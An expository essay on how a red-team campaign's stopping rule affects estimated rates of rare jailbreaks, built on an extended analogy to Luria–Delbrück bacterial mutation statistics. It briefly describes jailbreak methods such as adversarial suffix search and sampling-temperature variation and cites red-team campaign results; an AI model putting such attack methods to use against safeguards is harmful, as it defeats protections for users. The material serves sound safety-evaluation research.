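# Stopping by count or by budget: how the end of a red-team campaign changes the estimated rate of rare jailbreaks

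## What a jailbreak rate measures and what a stopping rule can change

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers of an AI model, who may be people or other AI models, send it inputs meant to make it break its safety rules and then check the replies. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets the model to produce output its rules forbid. A campaign is a series of attempts whose results the red-teamers report together. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a campaign of hundreds of thousands of attempts against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests.

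Red-teaming used to produce mostly qualitative findings, such as which attacks work and what they elicit. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that testers increasingly summarize the results as an attack success rate and use it to argue that one model is safer than another or that a fix worked.

A campaign's stopping rule is the condition that ends it. In a fixed-sample campaign, the testers choose the number of attempts in advance. In a fixed-budget campaign, they stop when a set amount of time, money or computing runs out, so the number of attempts depends partly on chance, because some attempts use more of the budget than others.

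### What counts as an attempt

An attempt is one scored trial against the model. It can be a whole conversation, but in the examples below it is a single prompt with a single reply. The choice of unit can change the reported number a great deal, as in a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues analyze.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The testers ran the search for 500 steps per request, sampled one reply to the final version, and got a success rate of 31%. Generation Exploitation keeps the request's wording and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The testers sampled 8 replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to select the most promising one. They counted the request as broken if the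 judge agreed that this reply was a success, and got a rate of 89%.

These two figures measure different things. If the model gives a harmful reply to a request only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful reply among 392 is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Much of the gap between 31% and 89% could therefore come from the number of tries, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

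Chouldechova and colleagues then separated the two effects in an experiment with 100 harmful requests and 49 replies per request at each setting. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). But the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made harmful replies less likely for many requests, but for others they raised the probability from almost zero to a small value, which is often enough to produce a harmful reply in 49 tries. In a related test, they sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unaltered requests at a high temperature and succeeded on 83% of them with the smaller Llama 2 7B. In an earlier study that used a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 published jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model.

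The jailbreak rate, $p$, is the probability that one attempt succeeds. It is defined per attempt because a rate that depended on the number of tries per request would not be stable.

### A rate needs a model, a source of attempts and a scoring rule

Even per attempt, $p$ depends on more than the model. Chouldechova and colleagues define what is being measured through a threat model with three parts: a distribution of harmful requests, the conditions under which the attacker works (access, resources, method), and the criteria for success. The requests and conditions together make up the source of attempts. A human or automated judge applies the criteria, usually with some errors.

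A poorly chosen set of requests can distort the jailbreak rate before any attack begins. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included ten about political activities, which its creators believed were against OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten closely and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless, so answering those two should not count as a failure by the model.

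The judge matters at least as much, especially when jailbreaks are rare. Let $t$ be the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The average measured rate is then

$$t\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000. The formula gives a measured rate of about 11 in 10,000, and about 10 of those 11 are harmless replies. The campaign against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 included an independent second scoring of every apparent success, which guards against this error but can't recover jailbreaks that the first judge missed.

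Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based judge scored the responses. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

They use cases like these to derive two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison of success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities must be comparable. A drug trial, for example, should not compare two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. The second is measurement validity, which means that each reported rate must be a sound measurement of its own quantity. If either condition fails, a larger sample does not fix the problem.

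A stopping rule can change the quantity being measured or the estimate of it. If success means "at least one jailbreak in however many tries the budget allowed", rates from campaigns with different budgets measure different quantities and can't be directly compared. If the quantity is the probability $p$ of a jailbreak per attempt, the stopping rule doesn't change it but can still push the estimate up or down, which is harder to see.

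### Estimators, ensembles and bias

An estimator is a method for estimating $p$ from the record of a campaign. The usual one is the pooled rate, which is total successes divided by total attempts. An ensemble is the set of all possible outcomes of a repeated experiment under one stopping rule, with their probabilities. The bias of an estimator is its average over the ensemble minus the true value of $p$.

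Suppose two testers attack a model whose true jailbreak rate is 20%. Anna always makes five attempts, while Ben continues until one succeeds. If each sees four refusals and then a jailbreak, both report a rate of 1 in 5, which matches the true rate. That sequence is equally likely under either rule ($0.8^4 \times 0.2$, or about 8%).

On other afternoons, Anna may see anything from zero to five jailbreaks, but her estimates average 20% over many campaigns, so her bias is zero. Ben succeeds on his first attempt 20% of the time and reports a rate of 100%. He needs two attempts 16% of the time and reports 50%, three attempts 12.8% of the time and reports 33%, and so on. He can never report zero, and his reports average about 40%, twice the true rate.

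Ben's rule changed which other records were possible and how often each would occur, but it didn't change the model or the record that he and Anna shared. A tester can't detect the bias from a single record, and neither can a reader of the published rate who doesn't know why the attempts ended where they did.

### The binomial model

Anna's campaign follows the simplest model of repeated trials. If a campaign makes $n$ attempts, with $n$ fixed in advance, and each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, then the probability of exactly $k$ successes is

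$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of any particular sequence with $k$ successes, and the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of such sequences. The average number of successes is $np$, so the pooled rate $k/n$ is unbiased here. The standard deviation of this rate, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

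For rare jailbreaks, the typical error in a campaign's estimate is large compared with $p$. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 attempts per campaign, about 37% of campaigns find no jailbreaks and report a rate of zero, another 37% find exactly one, and the remaining 26% find two or more. The estimates average out to the true rate. This lack of bias is useful, but it doesn't ensure that any one campaign's estimate is close to $p$.

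The assumption of equal probabilities looks doubtful, because requests differ enormously in how often they succeed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request its own "elicitation probability", the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and find many that are small but above zero. The binomial model still holds if every attempt uses a fresh request drawn at random from the same source, and $p$ is then the average elicitation probability over that source. The model fails if testers draw a few requests and repeat each one many times, because all attempts on one request have the same elicitation probability, so $n$ attempts give less information about the source than $n$ fresh requests would.

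A fixed-budget campaign drops a different assumption, that $n$ is set in advance. Whether this harms the estimate depends on what makes $n$ vary, and in particular on whether that cause is related to the successes.

### Clean campaigns and the rule of three

A clean campaign is one that found no jailbreak. Setting $k=0$ in the binomial formula gives its probability, $(1-p)^n$. The pooled rate is then zero, which is rarely a believable value for $p$, so the useful question is how high $p$ could be without making a clean result surprising. The usual convention draws the line at 5%:

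$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on the rate after $n$ attempts without a success. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Ten thousand are too few, since a model with exactly that rate would produce no successes in 10,000 attempts 37% of the time. If the judge catches only 80% of real jailbreaks, the limit rises to $3/(0.8n)$ and testers need 37,500 attempts.

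The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They credited a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. They collected published series of keyhole appendix and gall-bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They noted that the approximation is reasonably accurate even for small samples. With 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, while the exact limit is 14%.

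The limit is the highest rate that the test failed to exclude, but it is easy to misread as an estimate. A small campaign that finds no jailbreaks yields a high limit because it makes few attempts. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can therefore assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

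Bayesian methods instead start from a prior, a distribution over the possible rates before the test, and update it on the data. But with zero successes, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 30,000 clean attempts, a prior that makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely gives an average estimate of about 1 in 30,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, gives about 1 in 60,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites this conflict as a reason to build real knowledge into the prior, and cautions that deliberately conservative upper limits can backfire when used in a later decision. That seems right for decisions, but for stating which rates a clean campaign has excluded, the rule of three has the advantage that everyone can check it.

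### Why one in 10,000 matters

Jones and colleagues point out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A test of 1,000 attempts that finds no jailbreaks rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. Developers publish much smaller figures for behaviour other than jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, reported that one class of unwanted actions by its model Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

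ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). If one message in 10,000 were a jailbreak attempt (an invented share, for illustration) and one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the daily total would be

$$2{,}600{,}000{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} \times \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} = 26 \text{ jailbreaks}.$$

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, which gives an average of one harmful output a day. They treat this average as roughly the probability of at least one harmful output, which is accurate only when the average is well below one. Here the probability is about 63%. They also warn that scoring only one or a few replies per request can create a false sense of security.

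When jailbreaks are this rare, a campaign often finds only a handful or none, and the reason the testers stopped can matter as much as what they found. Suppose two campaigns test the same model with the same source of attempts and the same scoring rule, but one ends at a set count and the other when its budget runs out. How much do their estimated jailbreak rates differ on average, and which is higher? Under what conditions, if any, does the stopping rule make as sharp a difference as it does in bacterial cultures, where the distribution of mutants depends heavily on whether growth stops at a fixed population or at a fixed time?

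## Bacterial cultures stopped at a given size or at a given hour

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the liquid clears within a few hours as the cells die. It often turns cloudy again hours or days later because a few bacteria resisted the virus and multiplied. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, asked where those resistant cells came from. Either every bacterium had the same small chance of surviving an attack and survivors passed on their immunity, or some cells had already mutated to resistance while the culture was growing, before they were exposed to the virus.

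These explanations predict different amounts of variation between cultures. If resistance arises on contact with the virus, each cell is a separate trial, so the number of survivors follows the binomial model and, when survival is rare, its variance is about equal to its mean. If resistance arises during growth, each mutant passes it on to its descendants, so the count depends heavily on when the mutations happened. A mutation in the last generation leaves a single resistant cell, while one twenty generations earlier leaves about a million. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player puts in but rarely pays out a jackpot. Geneticists now use "jackpot" for an unusually large count of mutants.

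They started each culture with 50 to 500 bacteria, few enough that a resistant cell was unlikely to be among them. They let the culture grow until growth stopped, spread all or part of it on plates coated with virus, and counted the colonies that appeared. To check the counting method, they also took ten samples from a single culture. Those counts had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, about as close to each other as the binomial model predicts.

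In one series of 20 separate cultures, the samples from 11 contained no resistant bacteria, and the other nine contained 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 6, 35, 64 and 107. The mean was about 11 and the variance was 694. The counts varied in every series far more than sampling error can explain, which fits mutation during growth and rules out the simple version of immunity on contact.

### Estimating the mutation probability from mutant-free cultures

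Let $\mu$ be the probability that the division of a normal cell produces a mutant, $N$ the number of cells when growth stops, and $m$ the number of mutants among them. A culture that grows from a few cells to $N$ has gone through about $N$ divisions, so it has had about $\mu N$ mutations on average. The mutant count $m$ is usually larger than the number of mutations, because it includes all the descendants of each original mutant. (A jailbreak campaign has a counterpart to this only if one success leads to others.)

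The chance that all $N$ divisions pass without a mutation is $(1-\mu)^N$, or very nearly $e^{-\mu N}$. This is the same formula as for a clean campaign of $N$ attempts. If $P_0$ is the share of cultures with no mutants, then

$$\mu N \approx -\ln P_0.$$

Luria and Delbrück applied this to 87 cultures that they had plated whole. They found no resistant bacteria in 29 of them, a third, which gives 1.10 mutations per culture. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, so $\mu$ is about 5 in a billion. When they used the average number of mutants instead, they got about 24 in a billion from the same cultures. They traced the difference to an excess of early mutations, whose many descendants raise the average without affecting the number of mutant-free cultures.

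The mutant-free share makes poor use of the data, since a culture with one mutant counts the same as a culture with 400. Luria and Delbrück called the method inefficient, and *Proliferation Model Dependence in Fluctuation Analysis* rates its performance as generally poor. But Ycart and Veziris (2014), in *Unbiased Estimation of Mutation Rates under Fluctuating Final Counts*, found it reliable when at least about a tenth of the cultures are mutant-free, and robust to differences in how fast mutants grow. The method also shows the effect of a stopping rule most clearly, because $P_0$ depends only on the number of divisions and not on what happened to the mutants afterwards.

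### Stopping at a fixed size

In the 1943 theory, normal cells grow predictably, so stopping at a given hour is the same as stopping at a given size. Real cells divide at irregular times. *Large population solution of the stochastic Luria–Delbrück evolution model* (Kessler and Levine, 2013) showed that the choice of stopping rule can then greatly change the distribution of mutants. Their *Scaling solution in the large population limit* (2014) gives a longer derivation.

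In their basic model, a culture starts with $N_0$ normal cells, no cell dies, and every cell is equally likely to be the next to divide. When a normal cell divides, it produces one mutant with probability $\mu$. Mutants grow as fast as normal cells and never revert. In the fixed-size ensemble, every culture stops when it reaches exactly $N$ cells.

Let $P_N(m)$ be the probability that a culture of $N$ cells contains $m$ mutants. When one cell divides, the culture of $N+1$ cells can end up with $m$ mutants in three ways. It already had $m$ and a normal cell divided without mutating, or it had $m-1$ and a normal cell's division produced a new mutant, or it had $m-1$ and one of those mutants divided. The master equation adds up these possibilities:

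$$P_{N+1}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[(1-\mu)(N-m)P_N(m) + \mu(N-m+1)P_N(m-1) + (m-1)P_N(m-1)\Big].$$

Houchmandzadeh (2015), in *General formulation of Luria-Delbrück distribution of the number of mutants*, derives the distribution without using time. Laboratory cultures start slowly, speed up and then stop as food runs out, but a mutation can only happen at a division. The time between divisions therefore doesn't affect the distribution, and the standard results hold for any growth curve as long as mutants follow the same curve.

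To solve the master equation, Kessler and Levine assume that $N$ is large and $\mu$ is small but let their product $y=\mu N$ take any value. They write each probability as a series in powers of $\mu$ and keep, for each power, only the term that grows fastest with $N$. What remains depends on $\mu$ and $N$ only through $y$. They then pack all the probabilities into a generating function,

$$G(x,y) = \sum_m P_N(m)\,x^m,$$

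in which the coefficient of $x^m$ is the probability of $m$ mutants. This turns the master equation into a single differential equation,

$$y\frac{\partial G}{\partial y} + x(1-x)\frac{\partial G}{\partial x} = -y(1-x)\,G.$$

At $y=0$ there are no mutations and hence no mutants, so $G=1$ there. With that starting condition the solution is

$$G(x) = (1-x)^{\mu N(1-x)/x}.$$

This is the Lea-Coulson generating function, found in 1949. Lea and Coulson's model had mutants dividing at random but normal cells growing smoothly. Kessler and Levine get the same function when all cells divide at random, so the irregular growth of normal cells does not affect the result at fixed size. The number of founding cells does not affect it either, except for the very largest mutant counts. Letting $x$ go to zero gives the probability of no mutants, $e^{-\mu N}$.

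### Why the tail falls so slowly

A large mutant count usually comes from a mutation that appears early. A mutant that appears when the culture has $n$ cells multiplies at the same rate as the other cells, so it has about $N/n$ descendants when the culture reaches $N$ cells. To leave more than $m$ descendants, it must appear before the culture reaches $N/m$ cells. Those first $N/m$ divisions produce $\mu N/m$ mutations on average, so the chance of a family larger than $m$ falls as $1/m$, and the chance of a family of exactly $m$ falls as $1/m^2$.

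The Lea-Coulson function agrees. When $\mu N$ is small, it gives

$$P_N(m) \approx \frac{\mu N}{m(m+1)} \quad \text{for } m \ge 1.$$

If cultures average 0.1 mutations each, about one in 1,000 will contain 100 or more mutants. The $1/m^2$ tail appears for every value of $\mu N$ and ends only when $m$ approaches the size of the culture.

When $\mu N$ is large, a culture contains many mutant families, and $m$ is the sum of their sizes. Sums of many independent quantities usually follow a bell curve, but that requires a finite variance, and a $1/m^2$ tail is too heavy for that. A generalized version of the central limit theorem leads instead to the Landau distribution, which the physicist Lev Landau derived in 1944 for the energy that fast particles lose by ionization. It rises steeply to a peak and then falls slowly, again as $1/m^2$. A peak away from zero first appears when $\mu N$ passes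 2. For large $\mu N$ it sits at about

$$m \approx \mu N(\ln \mu N - 0.22).$$

In their longer paper, Kessler and Levine let cells die as well as divide and still found a Landau distribution at fixed size, with only the scale of $m$ changed. A difference in growth rates between normal cells and mutants does change the shape. If normal cells grow $r$ times as fast as mutants, the tail falls as $1/m^{1+r}$, so slow-growing mutants produce smaller jackpots.

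### A mean of 184 and a typical count of 21

For $\mu=10^{-7}$ and $N=10^8$, a culture has ten mutations on average. The most likely number of mutants is about 21, but the mean is about 184. Kessler and Levine use this example to show how poorly the mean describes a typical culture.

The mean is so high because of mutations that most cultures never have. A mutation at size $n$ has probability $\mu$ and adds about $N/n$ mutants, so the mean is

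$$\mu N\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{N}\right) \approx \mu N \ln N.$$

Each tenfold increase in the population adds about 23 mutants to the mean. There are eight such increases between one cell and $10^8$, so the first six contribute three quarters of the mean. But those six cover only the first million divisions, which produce 0.1 mutations on average, so about 90% of cultures have no mutation in that period. A laboratory that grows 20 cultures will therefore usually get an average well below 184, and occasionally one far above it.

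The variance is even less useful. A formula in *Mutant number distribution in an exponentially growing population* (Keller and Antal, 2018) gives a standard deviation of about 45,000 mutants for this example. Starting from 1,000 cells instead of one also lowers the mean from 184 to about 115, while the typical count stays near 21. Kessler and Levine conclude that estimating the parameters from the mean and variance is "essentially impossible".

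Later estimation methods try to limit the influence of jackpots. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the parameters under which the observed counts are most probable. Hamon and Ycart (2012), in *Statistics for the Luria-Delbrück distribution*, found that its calculations become unreliable once the largest count in a sample exceeds about 1,000. They propose averaging $z^m$ instead of the counts $m$ themselves, with $z$ between 0 and 1, so that a jackpot of 1,000 and one of 100,000 both contribute almost nothing. Their method is nearly as precise as maximum likelihood and much more stable.

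### Stopping at a fixed hour

Now suppose that every culture starts from one cell and stops at the same hour. The final population size is then random and varies widely. If the first cell divides late, all its descendants start late, and a culture that falls one doubling behind at the beginning ends up half as large. Once there are thousands of cells, early and late divisions balance out, but the lead or delay from the first few divisions remains.

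In this model the final population $N$ is approximately exponentially distributed, with probability density $\frac{1}{\bar N}e^{-N/\bar N}$, where $\bar N$ is the mean. About 10% of cultures end up smaller than a tenth of the mean, and about 5% end up larger than three times the mean.

A culture that reaches size $N$ still has probability $e^{-\mu N}$ of having no mutants. The share of mutant-free cultures at a fixed hour is the average of this over all possible sizes:

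$$P_0 = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\bar N}\,e^{-N/\bar N}\,e^{-\mu N}\,dN = \frac{1}{1+\mu\bar N}.$$

As $\mu \bar N$ grows, the mutant-free fraction of cultures stopped at a given hour falls much more slowly than $e^{-\mu\bar N}$, because some cultures are so small that they had little chance to mutate. With an average of ten mutations per culture, 9.1% of these cultures are mutant-free, about 2,000 times the 0.005% among cultures stopped at a fixed size.

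The same averaging works for the entire distribution of mutants. Applied to the Lea-Coulson function, it gives

$$F(x) = \frac{x}{x-(1-x)\,\mu\bar N\,\ln(1-x)},$$

which is what Kessler and Levine obtained from an exact fixed-time solution that Antal and Krapivsky had published in 2011. This distribution has no peak for any value of $\mu\bar N$. The probability is highest at zero mutants and falls from there, so the Landau shape never appears. The $1/m^2$ tail survives, though, until $m$ becomes comparable with $\bar N$. Jackpots therefore occur under both stopping rules, and for large $\mu\bar N$ the most striking difference is the number of cultures with few mutants or none.

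That difference comes from the spread in $N$. Whether mutants multiply has no effect on $P_0$, so prompt campaigns whose size varied as widely would also end with no jailbreaks more often than the fixed-sample formula predicts. In bacteria, growth affects $P_0$ by turning small differences in early timing into large differences in final size.

### When the two ensembles agree

Suppose the experimenter stops all cultures at the same hour, counts the cells in each, and looks only at those with exactly $N$. These cultures have all gone through the same number of divisions, and each division had the same chance of producing a mutant. The number of mutants should therefore have the same distribution as in cultures stopped at $N$ cells. Kessler and Levine confirmed this by extracting the terms for $N$ cells from the exact fixed-time solution. For large $N$, and for mutant counts well below $N$,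 they recovered the Lea-Coulson function.

The time a culture took to grow hardly matters once its size $N$ is known. Cultures that reach the same large size have all been growing for roughly the same time, because the random delays are short compared with the period of growth. Size still matters when the time is known, because cultures of the same age can differ several-fold in size.

Starting with many cells also makes the ensembles agree. With $N_0$ founders, the final population is the sum of $N_0$ independent families, and its relative spread shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. A culture is mutant-free only if every family is, so at a fixed hour

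$$P_0 = \left(1+\frac{\mu\bar N}{N_0}\right)^{-N_0},$$

which approaches $e^{-\mu\bar N}$ as $N_0$ grows. With an average of three mutations per culture, the mutant-free share is 25% for one founder, 7.3% for ten and 5.2% for a hundred. The fixed-size value is 5.0%.

Luria and Delbrück's cultures were well protected from this problem because each had at least 50 founders and grew until food limited its size. Both conditions made it reasonable for Luria and Delbrück to use $e^{-\mu N}$.

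### How far the estimate moves

An experimenter who stops single-cell cultures by the clock but uses the fixed-size formula will underestimate the mutation probability. If $\mu\bar N=3$, then 25% of cultures are mutant-free. The fixed-size formula turns this into

$$-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39,$$

which is 46% of the true value. Running more cultures doesn't help, because it only measures the 25% more precisely. The formula for the fixed-time ensemble, $\mu\bar N = 1/P_0 - 1$, gives the correct answer of 3.

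The error depends strongly on how many mutations an average culture has:

| True average, $\mu\bar N$ | Mutant-free at fixed size | Mutant-free at fixed time, one founder | Fixed-size formula applied to the fixed-time share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 0.095 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 25% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 9.1% | 2.40 |

The estimate is about 5% too low at 0.1 mutations per culture and too low by a factor of four at ten mutations per culture. The stopping rule therefore has little effect when most cultures contain no mutants.

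The fixed-size formula underestimates the mutation probability for any distribution of culture sizes. The curve $e^{-\mu N}$ bends upwards, so a culture below the mean size raises the mutant-free share by more than a culture equally far above the mean lowers it. The average of $e^{-\mu N}$ is therefore higher than $e^{-\mu\bar N}$, and the extra mutant-free cultures lower the estimate. Ycart and Veziris prove this and show that the stated uncertainty is also too small, which can lead to wrong conclusions in statistical tests.

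### What laboratories do about varying cell counts

Even careful laboratories don't get the same number of cells in every culture. Researchers usually estimate the number of mutations per culture and divide it by the number of cells. In *bz-rates*, a paper on a web tool for such calculations, Gillet-Markowska, Louvel and Fischer (2015) warn that this division can underestimate the mutation rate. In 2006, the geneticist Patricia Foster advised discarding cultures with unusual cell counts because no valid correction existed.

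Ycart and Veziris offer two corrections. The simpler one needs only the coefficient of variation of the final counts, $C$, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. If the uncorrected method gives $a$ mutations per culture, the corrected number is approximately

$$a\left(1+\frac{aC^2}{2}\right).$$

With $a=3$ and $C=0.2$, the correction is 6%. The approximation is poor when sizes vary as much as they do in single-cell cultures stopped at a given hour. There $C=1$, and the formula raises the estimate from 1.39 to only about 2.35, while the true value is 3. If the experimenter knows that sizes are exponentially distributed, the exact corrected estimate is $e^a-1$, which gives 3.

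The other correction uses the cell count of each culture. Ycart and Veziris compared the methods on 1,000 simulated experiments, each with 50 cultures of varying size. Estimates that ignored the variation were too low on average, and the simple correction removed the bias. Maximum likelihood with the individual cell counts did best, even though it required no assumption about how the counts were distributed.

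In practice the correction is often small. *rSalvador*, a paper on another software package for these experiments, cites a finding that coefficients of variation up to 0.2 have a negligible effect and that larger ones are rare. The paper describes counting every culture as often too laborious and gives priority to other problems, such as plating only part of a culture. Ignoring this variation seems reasonable for cultures that start from many cells and grow until their food runs out, but not for cultures that start from one cell and are stopped in the middle of growth.

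Stopping cultures at a fixed time can be harmless if they have already reached saturation. In the recent experiments for *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators shows how proofreading skews DNA polymerase error rates*, the experimenters grew every culture for 7.5 hours. That was long enough for the cultures to reach saturation, so food again limited their size. They also set aside three to eight cultures per assay to measure the final number of cells, and allowed for its variation in their estimates.

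Jackpots can distort estimates more than varying cell counts do. When Ycart and Veziris reanalyzed published data on drug resistance in tuberculosis bacteria, five of the ten original estimates in one set fell outside their new 95% confidence intervals, mainly because the original analysis had relied on the average number of mutants. For ethambutol resistance, where the cultures included large jackpots, they judged that this method could overestimate the mutation probability by several orders of magnitude.

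If the experimenter knows the size $N_i$ of each culture, the mutant-free method needs only a small change. Culture $i$ has no mutants with probability $e^{-\mu N_i}$ and at least one with probability $1-e^{-\mu N_i}$. The probability of the whole set of results is then

$$L(\mu) = \prod_{\text{mutant-free}} e^{-\mu N_i} \prod_{\text{others}} \left(1-e^{-\mu N_i}\right),$$

and the estimate is the value of $\mu$ that makes $L$ largest. A small culture without mutants now counts as weak evidence for a low mutation probability, and a large one as strong evidence. The calculation is the same whether the experimenter stopped the cultures by size or by the clock.

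## Jailbreak campaigns that run for a set period

Suppose red-teamers attack a model for a week and each attempt is independent. Attempts then correspond to cell divisions and jailbreaks to mutations, except that a jailbreak leaves no descendants, so there are no jackpots. Wide variation in campaign size should still produce more campaigns without a jailbreak than equal-sized campaigns with the same average would, as happens with mutant-free cultures. No published study appears to have applied the bacterial result to jailbreak testing, but the derivation is short.

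### If the testers count their attempts

Let $N$ be the number of attempts that a campaign completes before its time runs out, and $K$ the number that succeed. If the results have no influence on $N$, then campaigns with $N$ attempts average $pN$ successes, and their pooled rate $K/N$ averages $p$. This is true for every value of $N$, so it remains true when $N$ varies. A fixed-budget campaign is then as free of bias as a fixed-sample one. (The condition fails if, for example, participants stop after winning a prize.)

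Variation in campaign size reduces precision somewhat. Suppose half of all week-long campaigns contain 1,000 attempts and the other half contain 19,000. The average is 10,000, but the variance of the pooled rate is about five times what it would be if every campaign had 10,000, because the small campaigns lose far more precision than the large ones gain. Testers who run several campaigns can avoid most of this loss by adding up all the successes and all the attempts before dividing.

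A campaign that finds no jailbreaks needs no correction either, because the rule of three uses the actual number of attempts, whether testers chose that number in advance or it depended on the time available. In the example, the upper limit on the jailbreak rate is 3 in 1,000 for a small campaign and about 1.6 in 10,000 for a large one.

### If they know only the average size

Using the planned or average campaign size, $\bar N$, in place of the actual count can make the upper bound on the jailbreak rate too low. Suppose the true rate is 3 in 10,000. If every campaign makes exactly 10,000 attempts, 5% of campaigns find no jailbreaks. In the example with two sizes, 74% of the small campaigns and 0.3% of the large ones find none, which makes 37% overall. A reader who applies the rule of three to the average size would therefore conclude that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 in more than a third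 of campaigns, even though the rate is exactly that.

Dividing the number of successes by $\bar N$ is less harmful. The estimates still average $p$, although they scatter more, as long as $\bar N$ is the true average number of attempts. If $\bar N$ is an optimistic plan and the testers typically make only half that many attempts, the estimates average half the true rate.

In general, the share of clean campaigns is the average of $(1-p)^N$, or very nearly $e^{-pN}$, over all the sizes a campaign might have had. For a fixed size this is just $e^{-p\bar N}$. If attempts arrive at random but at a steady average rate, $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, and the average is

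$$P_0=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\bar N}\bar N^{\,n}}{n!}(1-p)^n = e^{-\bar N}\,e^{\bar N(1-p)} = e^{-p\bar N}.$$

Random arrival by itself therefore makes no difference to the share of clean campaigns.

The gamma distribution can describe wider variation. Its shape parameter $k$ sets the relative spread, so that the standard deviation of $N$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the mean. Its density is proportional to $N^{k-1}e^{-kN/\bar N}$. Multiplying by $e^{-pN}$ only changes the constant in the exponent from $k/\bar N$ to $k/\bar N+p$, and the integral is

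$$P_0=\left(\frac{k/\bar N}{k/\bar N+p}\right)^{k}=\left(1+\frac{p\bar N}{k}\right)^{-k}.$$

This is the formula for bacterial cultures that start from $k$ cells and stop at a fixed hour. When $k=1$, the sizes are exponentially distributed.

| Size of the campaign | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Clean campaigns when $p\bar N=3$ | $p\bar N$ at which 5% are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, $k=1$ | 100% | 25% | 19 |
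| Gamma, $k=2$ | 71% | 16% | 6.9 |
| Gamma, $k=3$ | 58% | 12.5% | 5.1 |
| Gamma, $k=10$ | 32% | 7.3% | 3.5 |
| Gamma, $k=25$ | 20% | 5.9% | 3.2 |
| Poisson, mean 10,000 | 1% | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| Fixed | 0% | 5.0% | 3.0 |

The last column replaces the 3 in the rule of three. If a reader knows only that campaigns of this kind average 10,000 attempts, a campaign that finds no jailbreaks puts the upper limit at 3 in 10,000 for a fixed size but at 19 in 10,000 for $k=1$. The ordinary rule's error always makes the model look safer than the evidence allows. With a spread of 20%, the error is about 6%, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties in red-teaming. So stopping by the clock gives a noticeably different limit from stopping by count only when the campaign size varies by a large fraction of its mean and the reader doesn't know the actual count.

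### What makes campaign size vary

An automated campaign with steady throughput will rarely vary this much. If the time per attempt has a standard deviation of $c$ times its mean, the number of attempts completed in a long fixed period has a relative spread of about $c/\sqrt{\bar N}$. With 10,000 attempts, that is 1% for $c=1$ and 3% for $c=3$. A slow attempt uses up a few extra seconds of the campaign, whereas a slow first division in a bacterial culture delays every later cell.

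A large spread must come from something that affects the whole campaign, such as a crashed server, a tighter usage limit, or the number of people who answer a call for volunteers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four campaigns in which paid volunteers sent about 695,000, 226,000, 569,000 and 198,000 queries. Anthropic ran these campaigns against successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that screen a chatbot's conversations and block harmful ones.

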